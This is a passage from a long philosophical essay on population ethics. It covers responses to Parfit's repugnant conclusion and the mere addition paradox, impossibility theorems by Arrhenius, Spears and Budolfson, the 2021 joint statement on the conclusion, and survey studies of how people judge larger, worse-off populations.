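But the critical level limits only how badly off the newcomers can be, and therefore how far everyone can fall together. It gives the original hundred no special protection. Adding 159 people at 80 would justify lowering the original hundred to 1. The average view doesn't protect the original hundred either if the newcomers are well enough off. All these views satisfy anonymity, and on all of them a loss to someone who exists in both outcomes weighs no more than an equal difference anywhere else.

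Jon and Mary are slightly worse off because they had Sally, and Huemer infers from their case that adding people can make up for a loss to those who already exist. That seems right when the loss is small and the parents chose it. The case is much weaker evidence that adding people can make up for a fall in existing people's welfare from 80 to 1.

The third claim needs a further premise about duty, which someone could reject while accepting the other two claims. We first consider the drawbacks of accepting or denying that Z is better.

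### Accepting Z

Huemer thinks we should accept the repugnant conclusion. He finds benign addition, the redistribution principle and transitivity obviously correct, whereas the case against the conclusion rests on one intuition that we have reasons to distrust. We imagine all large numbers in much the same way, so a billion years of some pleasure sounds hardly more attractive than a million. We are also bad at compounding small quantities. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet. Finally, it's hard to picture a life barely worth living without picturing one that is slightly bad.

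Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish philosopher who defends hedonistic utilitarianism, adds that many ordinary lives may be only barely worth living. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), he also argues that if the conclusion were repugnant in itself, it would stay repugnant however we filled in the details. He imagines that the excellent population is ten billion contented blue whales, never hungry or worried, and that the other population, Z, is a vast number of people whose joys slightly outweigh their troubles. In this case, it is no longer obvious that the whales' world is better.

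These points weaken the intuition without removing it. We can calculate the thickness of the paper, but whether the value of lives adds up in the same way is what is in dispute. Parfit replies to the point about large numbers that we don't need to picture billions of lives to understand the belief that *no* number of such lives would be enough. The whale example shows that some versions of the comparison are unclear, but Tännsjö grants that one excellent population that no Z could beat would make the repugnant conclusion false. His example may also work partly because we care more about people than about whales, although he doubts this.

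Those who accept the conclusion can also say that it has little bearing on policy. Huemer points out that as a population grows, average welfare will eventually fall so fast that total welfare falls too, and on the total view we should stop adding people before that happens. Total welfare eventually falls partly because, as Parfit notes, it takes many resources just to bring a person's life up to the neutral level, and those resources add nothing to the total. So in practice, nobody could turn a hundred lives at welfare level 80 into 8,001 lives at level 1.

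That is reassuring about what the total view would recommend, but it doesn't make the ranking more plausible. Parfit draws a comparison with someone who thinks that only suffering matters, which implies that it would be best if all life on Earth were painlessly destroyed. This person can't defend the view by pointing out that nobody is able to do this.

Accepting Z means accepting that it would be better for everyone in A to lose nearly everything that makes their lives good, if enough other people got a little. Whether that is worse than giving up one of Huemer's premises depends on how firmly we believe those premises in cases as extreme as this one.

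### Denying that "better than" is transitive

The philosopher Larry Temkin has suggested another way out, in which A may be better than B, B better than A+, and A+ still not worse than A. On this kind of view, which the philosopher Stuart Rachels also defends, different considerations can matter in different comparisons. For instance, inequality might count when we compare A+ with B, which contain the same people, but not when we compare A+ with A, where the worse-off people exist only in A+.

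Denying transitivity keeps all three of Parfit's initial beliefs, but we can't use a circular ranking to decide which outcome to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if an act is right only when no alternative has a better outcome, then no act in the mere addition paradox is right. It adds that Arrhenius has restated the argument in terms of what we ought to choose, without assuming transitivity, and that in his version every available act is wrong.

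One of Huemer's two further arguments for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose that, in the benign version, you prefer A to B, B to the enlarged population, and the enlarged population to A. You would pay a little to swap A for the enlarged population, a little more to swap that for B, and a little more to get back to A, leaving you with A and less money.

His other argument uses four unrelated things, p, q, r and s. Suppose that p is better than q, q than r, r than s, and s than p. Since p is better than q and r is better than s, p and r together are better than q and s together. But q is better than r and s is better than p, so q and s together are better than p and r together. Each pair is then better than the other, which is impossible.

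This argument assumes that if two things are each better than their counterparts, and nothing connects them, then the two together are better than the counterparts together. Applied to populations, this assumption is close to separability, and the average view violates it. On the average view, A is better than A+, and 800 people at 21 are better than 800 people at 20. Yet A+ with the 800 at 20 is better than A with the 800 at 21, because its average is higher (28 against about 27.6). So although the paradox doesn't rely on separability, one of Huemer's defences of its logic relies on something very similar. Someone can resist this argument by holding that no two populations are ever unrelated, because everyone's welfare affects the value of everyone else's existence, but the money pump still applies to them.

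### Ranking excellent lives above any number of poor ones

Parfit never accepted the repugnant conclusion, and near the end of his life he tried to avoid it by treating some lives as *lexically* better than others. On this view, every extra life worth living makes the world better, and the value of these lives does not diminish as their number grows. But the existence of enough people with excellent lives is better than the existence of any number of people whose lives are much less good. Parfit admitted that no scale of numbers can represent this ranking, and concluded that we shouldn't think of value as a scale.

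Two of his examples show that benign addition and redistribution are still a problem for this view. Let N be a large number of people.

| | N people | A million times N others |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | never exist |
| Alpha | 200 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 2 |

Alpha is surely better than Start. Y has far more total welfare than Alpha and is perfectly equal, so by the redistribution principle Y is better than Alpha, and therefore better than Start. Parfit rejects the redistribution principle here. He imagines that lives at 2 contain no art or science, no deep love or friendship, and no achievements. He thinks losing all of these makes Y worse than Alpha, even though a million people gain for each one who loses. He leaves open whether we ought to choose Alpha. If Alpha and Y were the only options, perhaps we ought to bring about Y, even though it is worse.

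His other example does not involve any great loss of quality.

| | N people | A million times N others |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | never exist |
| Raised A Plus | 101 | 95 |
| B (Parfit's version) | 99 | 99 |

Again, Raised A Plus is better than Start. Moving from Raised A Plus to Parfit's B takes 2 units each from N people and gives 4 units each to a million times as many. If this is an improvement, B is better than Start, and we can repeat the argument from 99 to 98 and so on down to 1. Parfit therefore denies that B is better than Raised A Plus. He says the two are "imprecisely equally good", meaning roughly that neither is better and a small improvement to one would not make it better than the other. He concedes that this is not plausible in itself, but argues that it is less implausible than the repugnant conclusion.

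That is a fair way to choose between premises, but it makes the view harder to accept, because we must doubt whether a small loss to one person is worth a larger gain to each of a million people who are worse off, when all of them have excellent lives.

Risk raises another problem. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, compares the certainty of a very large population with lives barely worth living with a gamble. The gamble almost always yields a population a tenth that size with equally poor lives, but has a tiny chance of yielding an excellent population instead.

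1. If the chance of the excellent population is small enough, the certainty is better. Suppose this is so when the chance is one in a hundred.
2. Then getting the excellent population instead of the small poor one can't be worth more than a million times as much as getting ten times as many poor lives.
3. But if extra lives don't diminish in value, adding vastly more of them must eventually be worth over a million times as much as that tenfold increase.
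4. So some huge population of poor lives is better than the excellent one, which is the conclusion Parfit wanted to avoid.

Parfit could hold that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the excellent population is worth more than any certain gain in the number of poor lives. Thomas finds that hard to believe, and it would make Parfit's view much more extreme than it first seems. Parfit could instead let the value of extra lives diminish, but he rejects such views because he thinks they cannot plausibly treat bad lives in the same way. Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that Parfit's view still implies a conclusion nearly identical to the one it was meant to avoid.

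Rendall offers a different justification for a lexical ranking and then explains why it fails in the mere addition paradox. Suppose a life at 80 is a success and a life at 65 is not. You might then prefer one life at 80 to any number of lives at 65, lived one after another. Rendall thinks we can infer that A is better than B, however many people B contains. Everyone within each population has the same kind of life, so asking which lives we would rather live doesn't ignore anyone with conflicting interests.

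In A+, the people at 80 would never swap their lives for lives at 65, but the people at 40 would gladly do so. Suppose every Italian prefers one evening at the opera to any amount of beer. A government choosing between opera tickets for everyone and beer for everyone should buy the tickets, but it shouldn't take away everyone's beer money so that one more person can go to the opera. Similarly, the excellence of the lives at 80 doesn't justify leaving the other hundred people at 40, because they don't get to live those excellent lives.

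So on Rendall's account A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A. Rendall presents this as an explanation of the paradox, not a solution to it, since it gives up transitivity. The account also gives existing people rather weak protection. On this ranking, it would be worse to lower the people in A directly to 65 to create others, but once the newcomers exist at 40, it would be better to lower the original hundred to 65.

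### Keeping the ranking but denying the duty

The remaining response is to accept that Z is better than A but deny that existing people must make the sacrifice. Most of us think we have some duty to improve the world, but only, as Arrhenius puts it, if we can do so without violating moral constraints and "at a not-too-high cost to ourselves". To bring about Z, existing people would have to give up nearly all their welfare, which is about as large a sacrifice as anyone could make.

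Parfit (1996), in *Acts and Outcomes*, gives an example in which whether an act is permissible depends on what else you could do. Suppose you could save a stranger's arm at great cost to yourself. Doing so would be admirable, but you may decline. Now suppose that for the same cost you could save both of the stranger's arms. It would then be wrong to save just one, though you may still decline to help at all.

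The same pattern could fit A, A+ and B. If only A and A+ are possible, creating the newcomers is not wrong. If B is also possible, whoever creates them may be obliged to share with them, and so to choose B over A+. Staying at A would still be permissible. The philosopher David Boonin-Vail proposed a solution along these lines, on which choosing B is worse than choosing A. Parfit agrees that it makes our beliefs about *choices* consistent.

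Parfit replies that the original paradox about *outcomes* remains. If B is better than A, we need a reason why choosing B would be worse. One candidate is that choosing A harms nobody, because the extra people would never exist. Parfit thinks this principle fails. A policy of using up natural resources could greatly lower the quality of life in the distant future and also change who is born, so that it would be worse for nobody, yet we have a reason not to adopt it. He also thinks that no ordinary moral constraint applies, since there is no rule against having more than two children. If everyone having four would make the outcome better, it is hard to see why that would be wrong.

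This is convincing when the choice is between two possible future populations, or when parents accept the loss themselves. It is much less convincing if a government would have to take the welfare from a hundred unwilling people. Imposing a loss of 79 units on someone to create other people looks like something a constraint might forbid. Tännsjö thinks we ought to bring about the better of two outcomes if other things are equal, and he mentions killing innocent beings and breaking promises as things that could make them unequal. He makes no similar exception for acts that merely make the person who performs them worse off.

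Denying the duty also does not refute the second claim. Suppose the hundred people in A freely chose to live at 1 so that 7,901 others could live at 1 too. Someone who accepts the total view, and objects only that nobody could have demanded this of them, would still have to say that they had made the world better.

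## Impossibility theorems and the repugnant conclusion when unaffected people exist

Parfit's repugnant conclusion compares whole populations, as if nobody else had ever lived. But every real choice about future people leaves some others unaffected, if only the dead. Unaffected people make no difference to how a separable theory ranks the options, so the theory either implies the repugnant conclusion regardless of who else exists or never implies it. A theory that is not separable can avoid the conclusion when nobody else exists but imply it when other people do.

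### The average view in a miserable world

Suppose 1,000 people will live at −100 whatever we do, and we can add either 10 people at 100 or 1,000 people at 1.

| Added | Total | Average | Change in score with critical level 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | −99,000 | −98.02 | +700 |
| 1,000 people at 1 | −99,000 | −49.5 | −29,000 |

If nobody else exists, the average view ranks adding ten people at 100 above adding any number of people at 1. If the miserable thousand exist, it ranks adding 1,000 people at 1 far above adding the ten, and adding just twenty people at 1 would also rank higher. The total view ranks the ten and the 1,000 people at 1 equally, and would rank 1,001 people at 1 above the ten. The critical-level view ranks the ten above the 1,000 people at 1 by the same margin whether or not the miserable thousand exist.

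The average view also ranks adding 1,000 people at −50 above adding the ten at 100, since the first option gives an average of −75. It can rank adding a larger, worse-off group higher even when every life is worth living, so this isn't just a symptom of its trouble with negative averages. Suppose 100,000 unaffected people live at 0.5. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to 0.51, while adding 100,000 people at 1 raises it to 0.75.

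The average view therefore favours adding huge numbers of people at welfare level 1 whenever the existing people are below that level, for the same reason that it rejects A+.

### Spears and Budolfson's theorem

Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that economists have defined the repugnant conclusion too narrowly by leaving out cases with unaffected people. Their definition allows an unaffected population of any size, including zero. They widen Gustaf Arrhenius's *very repugnant conclusion* in the same way. In that conclusion, a large population with many terrible lives, as well as lives barely worth living, is better than a population of excellent lives.

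Their theorem covers every complete and transitive ranking that satisfies anonymity and two further conditions. The first, *Aggregation*, requires that a fixed group of people matters less and less as the rest of the population grows. If enough other people all live at 10, say, then whatever the group's welfare, the whole population is better than one of the same size with everyone at 9.9 and worse than one with everyone at 10.1. The second requires at least one of the following:

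- If everyone in two perfectly equal populations has a life worth living, and one population is both larger and better off, it is better.
- A perfectly equal population of lives worth living is better than any perfectly equal population of lives worth avoiding.

Any such ranking implies the very repugnant conclusion for some unaffected population. The example with people at 0.5 shows why.

1. By Aggregation, ten excellent lives hardly matter among enough people at 0.5. The result is worse than if everyone lived at 0.6.
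2. Instead of the ten, add 100 people at −100 and a vast number at 1. By Aggregation again, the terrible lives and the people at 0.5 hardly matter, and the result is better than if everyone lived at 0.9.
3. A larger population at 0.9 is better than a smaller one at 0.6, so the second addition is better than the first.

On the average view, a million people at 1 would be enough. Together with the 100 terrible lives, they bring the average to about 0.95.

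The theorem covers the total view, the average view, variable-value views and their prioritarian versions. It does not cover critical-level views with c above zero, because they violate both alternatives in the second condition. With c = 30, for example, a hundred people at 20 score −1,000 and one person at 10 scores −20, while a hundred people at 1 score −2,900 and one person at −1 scores −31. The theorem also does not cover rank-discounted views or *maximin*, which ranks populations by their worst-off member, because they violate Aggregation. On these views, one very badly off person matters a great deal however many others there are.

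To cover these theories too, Spears and Budolfson widen the definition again, so that the tiny benefits can go to people who exist anyway. With c = 30, creating ten people at 100 adds 700 to the score. Creating ten people at −100 subtracts 1,300, but also raising 300,000 existing people by 0.01 each makes the net change +1,700. They prove that any ranking that meets the usual basic conditions, and satisfies either Aggregation or a very weak preference for equality, implies a conclusion of this kind.

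The trade-off in this last version, between many tiny gains and a few terrible losses, also arises when the number of people is fixed, so it is no longer really about population size. Spears and Budolfson intend this, because they want to show that repugnant implications are hard to avoid. If every plausible theory has one, having one can't be a reason to reject a theory.

Their argument assumes that if a repugnant conclusion in an otherwise empty world is enough to disqualify a theory, so is the same conclusion when unaffected people exist. A defender of the average view could deny this. They could say that Z disturbs us because it is a drab world that could have been splendid, whereas the world with 1,000 people at −100 can't be splendid either way. Adding ten people at 100 leaves 99 per cent of its people in misery, while adding 1,000 people at 1 leaves half in misery. Someone who cares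 about how well the world is going overall might find the average view's verdict quite reasonable.

That reply has some force when everyone shares a society, but much less when the miserable thousand died long ago or live in another galaxy, because it then faces the Egyptology objection. For someone who accepts separability, the premise is trivially true, because the two versions of the conclusion are equivalent. Spears and Budolfson are right that one can accept the premise without accepting separability, but the people most likely to reject it are those who think the quality of the whole world matters.

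How often a theory reaches the repugnant conclusion in practice also matters. The average view can reach it when existing lives are miserable, and if wild animals count and most of their lives go badly, the actual world may be closer to that case than to an empty world. For variable-value views, the number of unaffected people matters too. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) found that two leading views of this type come out nearly the same as the total view, given a very weak instance of the mere addition principle and plausible figures for the size and welfare of the past and future population.

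### Arrhenius's sixth theorem

Spears and Budolfson weaken what counts as repugnant until every theory qualifies. Arrhenius had worked in the other direction, looking for the weakest conditions that no theory can satisfy together. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proved that any ranking based on welfare that meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. His sixth and favoured theorem is in Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*. It assumes transitivity but not completeness, and it has five conditions:

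- *Egalitarian Dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
- *General Non-Extreme Priority.* Raising enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent lives is at least as good as giving one person a slight gain, however badly off that person is.
- *Non-Elitism.* A slight loss to one person is worth it if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
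- *Weak Non-Sadism.* There is some number of terrible lives such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding them.
- *Weak Quality Addition.* For any existing population, there are some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

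Every condition except the first also applies when there are unaffected people. The short proof in Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* uses a chain of populations, each at least as good as the one before. The numbers here are illustrative, because the conditions guarantee only that some sizes will work.

| | Population | Change from the previous population | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
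| 1 | 10 at 100, 110 at 3 | | |
| 2 | 110 at 100, 10 at −100 | 100 people rise from 3 to 100 and 10 fall from 3 to −100 | Non-Extreme Priority, repeated |
| 3 | 110 at 100, 20,000 at 1 | 20,000 lives worth living replace 10 terrible ones | Weak Non-Sadism |
| 4 | 20,110 at 2 | 110 people fall from 100 to 2 and 20,000 rise from 1 to 2 | Non-Elitism, repeated |
| 5 | 20,110 at 3 | Everyone rises by 1 | Egalitarian Dominance |

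The first and last populations both contain 110 people at 3, whom we can treat as unaffected. The choice is then between adding 10 people at 100 and adding 20,000 people at 3, and the second is better.

The same argument shows that adding enough people at 3 is better than adding 110 people at 100. If we lower ten of the people at 3 to −100 and raise a hundred others to 100, the result is at least as good, by Non-Extreme Priority. This outcome and the one with 110 people at 100 both contain a hundred newcomers at 100, so we can count those hundred as unaffected too. It follows that adding ten terrible lives at −100 and many people at 3 is better than adding ten excellent lives at 100.

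Thomas found a mistake at this point in Arrhenius's proof. Weak Quality Addition is false only if the same unaffected population works for any number of terrible lives, however bad. In the argument above, the unaffected people include the hundred who rose to 100, and we need more of these people if the terrible lives are more numerous or worse. So the proof shows only that no ranking can satisfy the other four conditions and a slightly stronger version of Weak Quality Addition. Thomas thinks the corrected conclusion is nearly as repugnant as the original.

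The total view satisfies every step in the table but violates Weak Quality Addition. The average view and critical-level views violate Weak Non-Sadism, which blocks the step from the second population to the third. That step lowers the average from 83 to about 1.5 and, with a critical level of c = 30, lowers the critical-level score from 6,400 to −572,300.

The theorem needs only an ordering of lives from worse to better, not numerical welfare levels, and Arrhenius points out that the conflict would remain even if we could measure everyone's welfare perfectly on one scale. He concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs must be false, and that this seriously challenges the existence of a satisfactory moral theory.

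### Why rejecting mere addition is not enough

People who think A+ is worse than A have a good reply to the sixth theorem. Suppose they avoid the mere addition paradox by holding that adding enough people at 1 to an excellent population makes it worse than Z. Adding ten terrible lives to an excellent population of trillions would be a tragedy, but the result could still be better than Z. If so, adding the ten terrible lives is less bad than adding the people at 1, and Weak Non-Sadism is false. The condition seemed obvious only because we were assuming that adding good lives isn't bad.

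The same reply works against Huemer's appeal to benign addition. If adding good lives can make things worse, we have no reason to expect that a small gain to the original people will always make up for this.

*Repugnance without Mere Addition*, a paper in *Economics and Philosophy*, accepts this reply and offers a theorem that survives it, the *Additive Impossibility Result*. The theorem replaces Weak Non-Sadism with a condition that compares whole populations: for some number of terrible lives, a population of only those lives is worse than any population made up only of lives worth living. This condition can hold even if adding good lives to a flourishing world makes it worse.

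In exchange, the theorem needs a stronger condition against repugnance. For any welfare level at which life is barely worth living, there must be some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible lives such that, *whoever else exists*, adding the excellent lives is better than adding the terrible lives together with any number of lives at that level. In Arrhenius's version, the number of excellent lives required may depend on who else exists, but here both numbers must be fixed in advance.

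The other premises are close to Arrhenius's. Non-Elitism and Non-Extreme Priority apply to comparisons between outcomes that contain the same people. Acyclicity, which is weaker than transitivity, requires that no chain of improvements leads back to where it started. The last premise is that a finite number of slight steps can lead from any welfare level to any lower one.

With illustrative sizes again, the premises make each of these populations better than the one before:

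| | Population | Why it is better than the one before |
|---|---|---|
| i | 2,010,010 at 1 | |
| ii | 10,010 at −100, 2,000,000 at 2 | Two million small gains outweigh 10,010 large losses |
| iii | 10,000 at −100, 10 at 100 | Adding 10 excellent lives is better than adding 10 terrible lives and 2,000,000 lives at 2, with 10,000 people at −100 unaffected |
| iv | 10,010 at −99 | Ten people lose a great deal and 10,000 worse-off people gain 1 each |
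| i | 2,010,010 at 1 | All the lives are worth living, and none were in the previous population |

The first population is therefore better than itself, which Acyclicity forbids.

Each theory must reject at least one step in the circle. The total view and the average view both reject the step from ii to iii, which relies on the condition against repugnance. On the average view, population ii averages about 1.5 and population iii averages −99.8. A rank-discounted view with β = 0.99 rejects the first step, because it gives so much weight to the worst off. A critical-level view with c = 30 accepts the first three steps but rejects the last. It ranks 10,010 people living at −99 above two million people whose lives are all worth living, an extreme instance of the sadistic conclusion.

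The paper's author thinks no plausible theory can accept that last verdict, and so rejects critical-level views with c above zero. Defenders of these views might answer that a critical level already commits them to the sadistic conclusion, so the theorem adds nothing new. That is true, but the theorem still limits what anyone gains by denying mere addition. Denying it was meant to confine the problem to comparisons between populations of different sizes. The theorem shows that anyone who denies mere addition must still either accept a repugnant conclusion when there are unaffected people, rank a world of misery above a world of good lives, or give up a principle about comparisons involving the same people that looked secure.

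The author accepts the repugnant conclusion, including the version with terrible lives, though it seems repugnant even when unaffected people exist. If we had to choose between a future in which our descendants live excellent lives and a drab one in which many more people have lives barely worth living, the existence of aliens in a part of the universe we can never affect wouldn't make the drab future any more attractive. The author accepts the conclusion because a large enough drab population contains more of what makes life worth living, so we can at least see how it could be true.

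The author also argues that the terrible lives add less to the conclusion's repugnance than they seem to. The same-person principles already imply that it is better for most of an enormous population to gain a little while a few fall into misery, as in the step from i to ii. So if an enormous population at 1 is better than an excellent one, the population that contains the terrible lives is too. Any extra repugnance must come from those principles, not from comparing populations of different sizes. This reasoning is sound, though it could equally lead someone to doubt the principles.

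### Can we always get there in small steps?

The most promising way to escape the theorems is to deny *finite fine-grainedness*, the assumption that a finite number of slight steps connects any two welfare levels. Arrhenius assumes only that there are finitely many welfare levels between any two, and thinks this is harmless because we can choose levels as close together as we like. In *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology*, Thomas (2018) replies that we can't take this view of welfare for granted.

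Suppose welfare consists of deep goods, such as love and knowledge, and ordinary comforts, and that no amount of comfort makes up for any loss of the deep goods. If we reduce an excellent life little by little to one that contains only comforts, at some point we have to remove the last of the deep goods, and that loss is not slight, however little was left. We could then accept that slight losses to the well off are worth it when enough worse-off people gain, and still deny that 110 people should fall from 100 to 2 so that 20,000 can rise from 1 to 2.

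A ranking that gives absolute priority to the deep goods, much as Parfit's late view does to excellent lives, satisfies all the compelling conditions in four of Arrhenius's six theorems. The other two theorems assume that any loss to the better off can be outweighed if enough worse-off people gain. Thomas objects that this condition doesn't properly reflect egalitarian intuitions. Someone can care about equality without thinking that a trivial gain for others is worth losing everything of great value.

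*Repugnance without Mere Addition* defends the assumption by changing an excellent life in small steps. Each step either makes one second slightly more painful or adds another second, and changes the life's welfare only slightly. Enough steps produce an extremely long life of constant agony, which is worse than any ordinary life, so the chain must have passed every level in between.

Erik Carlson has suggested two ways such a chain could contain a sudden drop. A certain level of pain may be incompatible with friendship or understanding, so that a little more pain removes something of great value, or pain may become disproportionately worse as it increases. The author replies that these goods fade gradually, since pain that nearly overwhelms your capacity for friendship has already taken most of it away. The author also finds it implausible that 64 seconds of pain at intensity 64 could be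 twice as bad as 63 seconds at intensity 63, let alone a million times as bad.

This is persuasive about pain and its effects, but it doesn't quite refute the view that deep goods have absolute priority. Someone who holds that view can agree that deep goods fade gradually and still insist that even a trace of them outweighs any amount of comfort. They then have to say that the last trace of friendship matters more than any amount of ordinary pleasure, which is much harder to believe than the same claim about a whole friendship.

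Introducing risk avoids the disagreement. Thornley has shown that the two same-person principles can be weakened so that one person faces only a tiny chance of a loss instead of a certain loss. Even if losing the last of the deep goods is not a slight loss, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it seems to be one. Versions of Arrhenius's theorems built on such principles apply to rankings of risky prospects and do not need finite fine-grainedness. These are the rankings we would actually use, because all our choices have uncertain effects on who will live. Someone could still refuse to accept any chance of losing a deep good for any amount of comfort, but this would rule out nearly everything people do for convenience, such as driving to a restaurant.

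*Population ethics under risk* (2025) also extends the theorems to risk, by a more general method. It assumes that one prospect is better than another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens, and better in some possible circumstance. Suppose a coin toss gives one of the populations in a theorem if it lands heads, and some fixed population if it lands tails. Each step in the theorem then becomes a step between risky prospects, and the same contradiction follows. This method keeps the original premises, so it doesn't address the objection that finite fine-grainedness is false.

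Calvin Baker used to think that views giving absolute priority to some lives were the best available, partly because they avoid Arrhenius's theorem when there is no risk, but now thinks this was a mistake. Part of the case against these views is that enough barely bad lives are worse than a given number of hellish ones.

### The 2021 statement

Twenty-nine researchers, including Broome, Greaves, Tännsjö and MacAskill, published a joint statement in *Utilitas* titled *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues 2021). They agreed that a theory of population ethics can be minimally adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that escaping the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research in the field.

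They agreed on this for different reasons. According to Spears (2021), one of the 29, some think the repugnant conclusion is true. Others are unsure, but think it would not matter much if it were, or that it is one consideration among many. Still others think it makes no sense.

Spears announced the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several commenters objected to it, including one who accepted all of its claims. They complained that it contained little argument and amounted to an opinion backed by famous names. One cited the philosopher Agnes Callard's view that philosophers should not settle questions by petition, and worried that a junior researcher with a good idea about the repugnant conclusion might now struggle to get it heard. The same commenter noted that nobody had surveyed the field, so thirty equally prominent people might hold the opposite view. Another thought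 the statement would have little effect because it didn't propose a better way to do population ethics.

Others defended the joint statement, arguing that the case against relying on the intuition had been in print for decades, so repeating it would not have counted as original research, and a joint statement was perhaps the only way left to get attention. They added that scientists often publish similar short letters. Spears replied that population ethics has always involved economists and policy researchers as well as philosophers, that collaborative statements are normal in such fields, and that this one takes a substantive position.

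The critics are right that 29 signatures are not an argument, and agreement for incompatible reasons is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who signed because they think the repugnant conclusion is true and someone who signed because they think it is meaningless do not support each other. But the position they share is modest, and the impossibility theorems independently support it. If every theory has to give up something that seems obvious, no single intuition, including the one against Z, should be enough to rule out a theory. The repugnant conclusion can still count heavily against a theory, as Baker thinks it does for many people.

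## Surveys of how people judge larger and worse-off populations

Parfit built the mere addition paradox from three beliefs that he expected most of us to share. One was that A+, where extra people live at welfare level 40 alongside people at 80, is not worse than A, where only the people at 80 exist. Survey evidence on whether people believe this is mixed at best.

### A choice like the one between A and A+

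*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with American adults. In the one closest to mere addition, 482 people compared two possible civilisations. The researchers described happiness on a scale from −100 to 100, where lives above zero are worth living and lives below zero are not. The smaller civilisation had 1,000 people at 100. The larger had 1,000 people at 100 and another 1,000 at 10, 50 or 90. To keep social inequality out of the comparison, the researchers told participants that the two groups lived too far apart ever to meet.

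Respondents rated which civilisation it would be better to bring into existence, from 1 (the smaller is much better) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (the larger is much better). Some were told to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. Separate groups judged mirror-image civilisations of unhappy people. The table shows the average answers.

| First thousand | Extra thousand | Gut reaction | Reflection |
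|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.71 | 3.39 |
| 100 | 50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| 100 | 90 | 4.17 | 4.48 |
| −100 | −10 | 5.73 | 5.54 |
| −100 | −50 | 5.39 | 5.02 |
| −100 | −90 | 4.70 | 4.35 |

People tended to think that adding a thousand people at 10 was worse than not adding them. After reflection, they were about evenly split over adding people at 50 and slightly in favour of adding people at 90.

Caviola and colleagues describe these answers as leaning towards the average view. The answers about happy people don't show that, because a critical level between 50 and 90 would produce the same pattern. The answers about unhappy people are better evidence for it. Adding a thousand people at −90 makes things worse on any critical-level view with c at or above zero, but on the average view it is an improvement if everyone else is at −100. Respondents tended to judge it an improvement, even after reflection.

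### Whether extra happy people count at all

Respondents might have rated the larger happy civilisation lower because they think creating happy people isn't good, as the intuition of neutrality implies. Other answers are evidence against this. When 157 people imagined adding one person to a world of a million people at zero, they rated the change 5.06 on average if the new person was at 100 and 3.08 if the new person was at −100, where 4 again means no better or worse. This is a weak test of neutrality, since someone who believes in a neutral range can still think it good to create a person with a superb life.

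A follow-up question in the first experiment, which asked how good or bad it is for new happy people to come into existence if they are less happy than the existing average, is a better test. The average answer was 4.85, on the "good" side. The question puts the choice between A and A+ into words, and people answered it differently from the version with numbers. Among those asked about happy people, 27 per cent favoured adding them in the general question but leaned against it in the specific comparisons.

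In *The Asymmetry of population ethics*, the economist Dean Spears (2020) asked people about a couple deciding whether to have another child, and found similar support for extra lives. The asymmetry is the view that a child's expected misery is a reason against having it, while its expected happiness is no reason in favour. According to Caviola and colleagues, nearly 75 per cent of respondents thought that both the expected misery and the expected happiness mattered morally, and only 15 per cent gave the answer that fits the asymmetry.

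Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that confounding factors make the survey invalid. Spears answers in *Reply to Aaron* that the asymmetry conflicts with several combinations of principles that have strong support from both intuition and argument. That is a reason to doubt the asymmetry, but it doesn't answer the objection about confounding factors.

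People disagree about whether adding happy people is good when the numbers are large. Spears (2017), in *Making people happy or making happy people?*, asked people to rank populations of "10 billion" or "many more" with bad, good or excellent lives. Caviola and colleagues report that 46 per cent ranked the larger population higher when all the lives were excellent, and 35 per cent when they were good. When the lives were bad, 69 per cent ranked the smaller population higher.

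### Trading numbers against average welfare

In another experiment by Caviola and colleagues, 825 people chose between civilisations with the same total happiness, such as 4,000 people at 60 and 6,000 at 40. They clearly preferred the smaller, happier one (the average rating was 2.28, where 4 means no preference).

A further 461 people compared 1,000 people at 100, or at −100 in the unhappy version, with a much larger population. For the happy civilisations, the average answers were:

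| Larger population | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

So people would accept a small fall in average happiness for a hundred times as many people, but not a fall to 50, even for a million times as many. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people require some minimum average. A critical level above 50 would also explain this. None of the experiments included a population with an average happiness of 1, so they did not test the repugnant conclusion itself, although Caviola and colleagues expect people would reject it.

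Reflection moved answers towards the total view in both experiments. The instruction to distrust a first reaction can't have only pushed people towards the middle of the scale, because those who already favoured the 100,000 at 90 favoured them slightly more after reflection. Caviola and colleagues suggest that averages are easier to see, since comparing totals takes a multiplication. They add that reflection might not favour totals in a survey that made totals easier to read than averages.

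Asking people to reconsider can also move them away from the total view. In *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour* (Schönegger and Grodeck 2022), 600 people endorsed general principles about population and then judged particular cases that might conflict with them. As the title of the published chapter, *Concrete Over Abstract*, indicates, people tended to keep their judgement about the case and revise the principle. If the respondents who welcomed less happy newcomers in general but not in the specific comparisons also revised their principle, they would end up further from the total view.

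### Whether unaffected people change the answer

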